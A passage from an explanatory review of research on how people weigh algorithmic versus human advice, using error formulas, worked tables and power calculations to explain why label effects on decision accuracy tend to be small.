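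Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) found a similar pattern among retail planners who adjusted an AI system's forecasts. Large upward adjustments were common but usually inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer but more accurate. A company could therefore do better by discouraging small adjustments and asking planners to justify upward ones than by banning adjustments.

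Whether adjustments help on average also depends on how researchers measure error. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013), Davydenko and Fildes showed that the same adjustments could look helpful on one measure and harmful on another. Percentage errors are a particular problem for slow-selling products. If a planner changes a forecast from 5 units to 8 and the shop sells only 1, the error rises from 400% to 700%, which can outweigh many improvements on products that sell in the thousands. On the measure Davydenko and Fildes recommend, which compares the errors before and after adjustment for each product, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy.

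## Why the differences in accuracy are small

In Logg and colleagues' label experiments, people gave advice roughly one and a half times as much weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. A change of that size usually has a small effect on accuracy, mostly for arithmetic reasons that differ between numerical estimates and yes-or-no decisions.

### From weight on advice to accuracy

Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.3 ends up with an estimate that is 30% advice and 70% their own first guess. The error in that estimate is the same mixture of the adviser's error and their own. Squaring the error and averaging it over many cases gives:

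mean squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rsa

Here w is the weight on advice, s is the decision maker's typical error and a is the adviser's. A typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in the same units as the estimates. The correlation r is 0 if the two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The formula assumes that neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and that the weight doesn't depend on who is closer to the truth. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) analyses the case in which r is 0.

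Suppose the decision maker is typically off by 20 pounds. The table shows what happens when the weight on advice rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the two averages in the photograph task:

| Adviser's typical error | Correlation of errors | Final error at weight 0.30 | Final error at weight 0.45 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 15.23 | 14.21 | −1.02 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 17.78 | 17.35 | −0.43 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.14 | 18.98 | −0.16 |
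| 15 | 0.5 | 16.71 | 15.52 | −1.19 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 20.07 | 21.25 | +1.18 |

When the adviser is as good as the decision maker and the correlation is 0.5, putting the extra weight on the advice reduces the typical error by less than half a pound. It reduces the error more when the adviser is better than the decision maker, and increases it when the adviser is much worse.

The best weight is:

best weight = (s² − rsa) / (s² + a² − 2rsa)

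*Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method of combining two forecasts to Bates and Granger in 1969. When the adviser and the decision maker are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. Any other weight adds to the squared error:

extra squared error = (weight − best weight)² × (s² + a² − 2rsa)

The second bracket is the average squared distance between the first estimate and the advice, which is 400 in the second row of the table. The best weight there is 0.50, so a weight of 0.30 is off by 0.20 and adds 16 to the squared error, while a weight of 0.45 is off by 0.05 and adds 1. Both amounts are small compared with the squared error of 300 that remains at the best weight.

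Accuracy therefore falls very little near the best weight, and it falls equally on both sides of it. People who give one adviser a weight of 0.4 and an equally good one a weight of 0.6 have the same typical error with both, 17.4 pounds, although they rely on the second much more.

A decision maker can seriously misjudge an adviser and still gain most of the accuracy the advice offers. Bednarik and Schultze consider a decision maker who overrates their own ability, relative to the adviser's, by a factor of three. If the two are equally good and their errors are unrelated, this person gives the advice a weight of 0.25. That removes 37.5% of the squared error in their first estimate, compared with 50% at the best weight.

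Forecasters call a version of this the forecast combination puzzle. Simple averages of several forecasts are often more accurate than averages with carefully calculated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews work showing that the best weights improve little on a simple average when they are close to equal. Calculating the weights from limited data also introduces errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains that when equal weights are best, estimating the weights can only make the combined forecast worse.

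### What an average weight hides

The table is based on the assumption that everyone gives the advice the same weight, but people vary a lot. Bednarik and Schultze cite experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people chose one of the two estimates in close to half the cases and averaged them in about a fifth.

Suppose 45% of people fully adopt the estimate of an equally good adviser and the other 55% ignore it. The average weight on the advice is 0.45, but nobody averages the two estimates, so the typical error stays at 20 pounds. It would also be 20 pounds if only 30% adopted the adviser's estimate.

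In the photograph task, the weights people gave the advice had a standard deviation of 0.37 when it was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.35 when it was labeled as a human's. If the weights in the second row of the table varied that much, for reasons unrelated to the errors, the typical error would be 18.9 pounds at an average weight of 0.45 and 19.1 pounds at 0.30. The higher average weight would then reduce the typical error by about 0.24 pounds instead of 0.43.

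### Yes-or-no decisions

On a yes-or-no question, advice can change whether an answer is right only if the adviser and the decision maker disagree. One of them must then be right and the other wrong. If people never change their minds when the adviser agrees with them, the gain in accuracy is:

gain = d[q·x − (1 − q)·y]

Here d is how often the person and the adviser disagree, and q is how often the adviser is right when they do. People switch to the adviser's answer at rate x when it is right and at rate y when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* uses an equivalent formula.

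Suppose a reviewer and an adviser disagree on 35% of questions, and in those cases the adviser is right 65% of the time and the reviewer is right the rest of the time. If the reviewer switches to the adviser's answer in 40% of the disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, accuracy rises by 4.2 percentage points. If the reviewer switches in 46% of them, it rises by 4.8 points. Switching 6 points more often therefore adds only 0.6 points of accuracy.

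When people can't tell right advice from wrong, the gain in accuracy is the switching rate times the adviser's advantage in accuracy. In the example, the adviser is right 10.5 percentage points more often than the decision maker, so always switching would gain 10.5 points, and switching 40% of the time gains 4.2.

Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in some of these disagreements (21% of all cases) and wrong in the rest (13%). People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. By the formula, switching to right answers raised accuracy by about 7.1 percentage points and switching to wrong ones lowered it by 2.6, a net gain of 4.5. The formula is only a rough guide to these data, because the paper's estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain closer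 to 3 points. If a label made people 6 points more likely to switch, whether the AI was right or wrong, accuracy would rise by about half a point.

### The larger difference in the art task

Vodrahalli and colleagues' art task doesn't fit this calculation. The advice was about 11 percentage points more accurate than participants' first answers, and participants changed 6.4 points more of their answers when the advice was labeled as AI. If they had switched to the advice in those extra cases regardless of whether it was right, accuracy should have risen by about 0.7 points. The actual difference was 4.7 points, or about one and a half more correct answers per person out of 32.

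Selective switching could explain part of the excess. With the AI label, participants gained 11.8 points, slightly more than the advice's whole advantage over their first answers. Switching at random couldn't produce that gain, because final accuracy would lie between the accuracy of participants' first answers and that of the advice. The AI label may have encouraged people to switch mainly when they were unsure, and so more often wrong. But the effect would have to be large. At the rates in the earlier example, switching to right advice would have to rise by about 21 percentage points without any rise in switching to wrong advice.

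How the researchers counted changed answers also matters, because moving the slider by 3.5% of its width was enough, whether or not it crossed the midpoint. Moving from 20% to 40% of the way along the slider counted as a change even though the person was still choosing the same period for the painting, while moving from 49% to 51% switched periods but wasn't counted. The rate of switches between periods could therefore have risen by much more than 6.4 points, or by less. Vodrahalli and colleagues have released their data, so it should be possible to count these switches directly.

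Chance probably contributed too. If all the answers were independent, the difference in final accuracy between two groups of this size would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The true standard error is higher because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole 4.7-point difference, but it could easily explain part of it, especially since art had the largest difference of the four tasks.

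The results remained inconclusive when the researchers repeated the experiments elsewhere. After accounting for people's beliefs about the two sources, they estimated that the AI label made people move the slider less often in the UK and more often in Asia, but neither estimate was as large as twice its standard error.

### Equal advice and equal use

The formulas also help to judge five possible explanations for small differences in accuracy between the sources: equally good advice, similar use of both sources, gains and losses that cancel out, errors nobody could have seen, and samples too small.

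In the label experiments, part of the explanation is certainly that the researchers made the human and algorithmic advice equally good. The two sources were also equally good in Sele and Chugunova's experiment and, by coincidence, almost equally accurate for the Osaka students. These experiments could therefore reveal little or none of the advantage that algorithms often have in practice.

But even a real advantage in accuracy shrinks when people give advice little weight, as in the earlier example with the average of 314 guesses. The same happens with yes-or-no decisions. If an algorithm is right 85% of the time and a colleague 75%, and people switch to the advice of either in a random 40% of disagreements, their final decisions are only 4 percentage points more accurate with the algorithm's advice than with the colleague's, rather than 10.

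People also use the two sources similarly in some experiments. Sele and Chugunova's participants adjusted both kinds of recommendation equally often, and the dermatologists changed nearly the same share of their answers under either label. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a personal AI's advice a weight of 0.41 and a human expert's 0.44. With equally good advisers and a correlation of 0.5, those weights would make typical errors differ by only 0.05 pounds.

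That similarity is uncertain, however. A different method in the same paper gives the human expert a weight of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. And similar use of the two sources can't be the general explanation, because people in other experiments, including Logg and colleagues' participants and the Osaka students, clearly gave them different weights.

### Gains and losses that offset each other

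When people follow an adviser more, they usually follow both its good and its bad advice more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares four interfaces for an AI that was right 75% of the time. The experiment had no human adviser, but the interfaces changed how much people relied on the AI, as a label might:

| | Lower-reliance interface | Higher-reliance interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
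| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The final row follows from the other two. Relying more on the AI gained 7.2 points on the questions where it was right and lost 2.1 where it was wrong, so the losses offset less than a third of the gains. If the AI had been right only 47% of the time, the gains and losses would have cancelled out almost exactly. None of the interfaces made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and with both interfaces in the table people did worse than if they had always followed the AI.

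In general, gains and losses cancel out completely only when the adviser is right in about half of the disagreements, or when people are better at spotting wrong advice but rely on the adviser less. In most of the label experiments that scored answers, the advice was better than people's first answers, so offsetting losses made the differences smaller but don't explain a difference of zero.

*Beyond AI advice* separates people's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong, and concludes that people are usually too reluctant to accept advice and poor at judging it. In the paper's model, a label could make people more willing to accept advice without improving their judgement. For example, they might accept 47% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, up from 34% and 20%. With the average rates of disagreement, this large change in behaviour would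 raise accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

The overall rate at which people follow advice can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy, as in the example of the selective and random reviewers. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) consider a person who follows two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Between a third and all of the person's decisions can be right, depending on which recommendations they override.

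Very different behaviour can also lead to the same accuracy. If an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, a reviewer who always follows it gets 70 right. A reviewer who overrides it 40 times, correcting 20 mistakes and making 20 new ones, also gets 70 right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that two ways of improving decisions can look equally effective even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other less. They recommend measuring reliance and accuracy separately.

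### Errors that nobody could have seen

Some errors remain no matter how people use the advice. In the maths task, for example, neither the model nor the reviewer could know how well a student had slept before the test, so both would be wrong in the same direction.

In the formula for numerical estimates, such errors raise the correlation r. When two equally accurate people have a typical error of 20 pounds and a correlation of 0.5, half of their squared error is shared. The shared part amounts to a typical error of 14.1 pounds, which would remain even if they averaged their estimates with those of a thousand similar people. The lowest typical error the two can reach together is 17.3 pounds, so advice can reduce the error by less than 3 pounds, and the difference between algorithmic and human advice can only be part of that.

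Shared errors also make differences in avoidable error harder to see. Suppose reviewers reduce the avoidable error to 8 pounds with one adviser and 10 pounds with the other, and a further 15 pounds of typical error is unavoidable and unrelated to the rest. The total errors are then 17.0 and 18.0 pounds, so a 20% reduction in avoidable error reduces total error by less than 6%.

When a person and their adviser are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, they give the same answer, so no disagreement reveals the error. In the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. This includes 13% of cases in which people disagreed with the AI and 10% in which they made the same mistake and the advice confirmed it.

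Shared errors plausibly explain much of what happened in the maths task, but Sele and Chugunova's participants gave no first estimates, so the correlation between errors cannot be calculated. Shared errors explain less in experiments where the mistakes were noticeable, as with the chest X-rays.

### Samples too small to find a small difference

Even a real difference can go unnoticed if a study is too small. The number of independent yes-or-no decisions needed in each group is approximately:

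decisions per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

Here p is the average accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which means the study would detect the difference four times out of five. At an accuracy of around 75%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,200 decisions per group. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 25 times as many, about 30,000.

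These numbers assume that every decision is independent. But most experiments ask each person many questions, and someone who is good at the first few is likely to be good at the rest. If each person answers 32 questions and people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about 10 points, each group needs about two and a half times as many answers. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 95 people per group, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 2,300. Vodrahalli and colleagues had about 50 to 75 people per label in each task.

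Researchers can reduce these numbers by letting each person use both sources, as Sele and Chugunova did, or by comparing each person's final answers with their first ones. Both methods remove some of the effect of differences in ability between people. Neither makes up for having too few questions, because a different set of students or paintings might still give a different result.

A study can also be large enough to detect a difference in reliance but far too small to detect the resulting difference in accuracy. Logg and colleagues chose their sample sizes in advance, mostly for a power of 80%, but their main measure was weight on advice. Detecting a label effect as large as the one in the photograph task takes about 90 people per group. If that effect reduced the typical error from 17.8 to 17.3 pounds, as in the example with equally good advisers, detecting the improvement from final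 errors alone would take about 15,000 independent estimates per group.

A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that two sources lead to equal accuracy. Among the recommendations that Sele and Chugunova's participants did not change, the human ones were 0.76 percentiles closer to the truth than the algorithmic ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 percentiles further away to about 2.1 percentiles closer. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference more than three times as large as the effect of review.

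To show that two sources of advice are practically equal, researchers must decide how large a difference would matter and show that the true difference is probably smaller. *Beyond AI advice* treats anything within 1 percentage point as practically equal, and uses this standard to show that its tiebreaker procedure was meaningfully better, by 4.5 points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). A study could use the same standard to show that algorithmic and human advice are practically equal, if the whole interval for the difference between them lay between −1 and +1 points. Even if the true difference were exactly zero, this would take about 32,000 independent decisions per group, far more than any of the label experiments had.

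### When to expect large differences

The source of advice should matter most when one adviser is much better than the other and people follow both often. If people switched to either adviser's answer in 80% of disagreements, their decisions would be 16 percentage points more accurate with advice from an algorithm that was right 90% of the time than with advice from a colleague who was right 70% of the time.

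A label alone can also make a large difference if the advice is much better than people's own judgment. In one dataset in *Beyond AI advice*, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, so every 10-point increase in unselective switching would raise accuracy by 3.6 points. In another dataset, on the tone of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the same increase would lower accuracy by 0.4 points.

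Large differences are also likely if people can recognise one adviser's mistakes much more easily than the other's. Suppose two advisers are equally accurate, people disagree with each in 35% of cases, and each is right in 65% of those disagreements. Suppose also that people switch to right advice from either adviser 50% of the time, but switch to wrong advice 10% of the time with one adviser and 50% with the other. Their final accuracy would then differ by almost 5 points between the two advisers.
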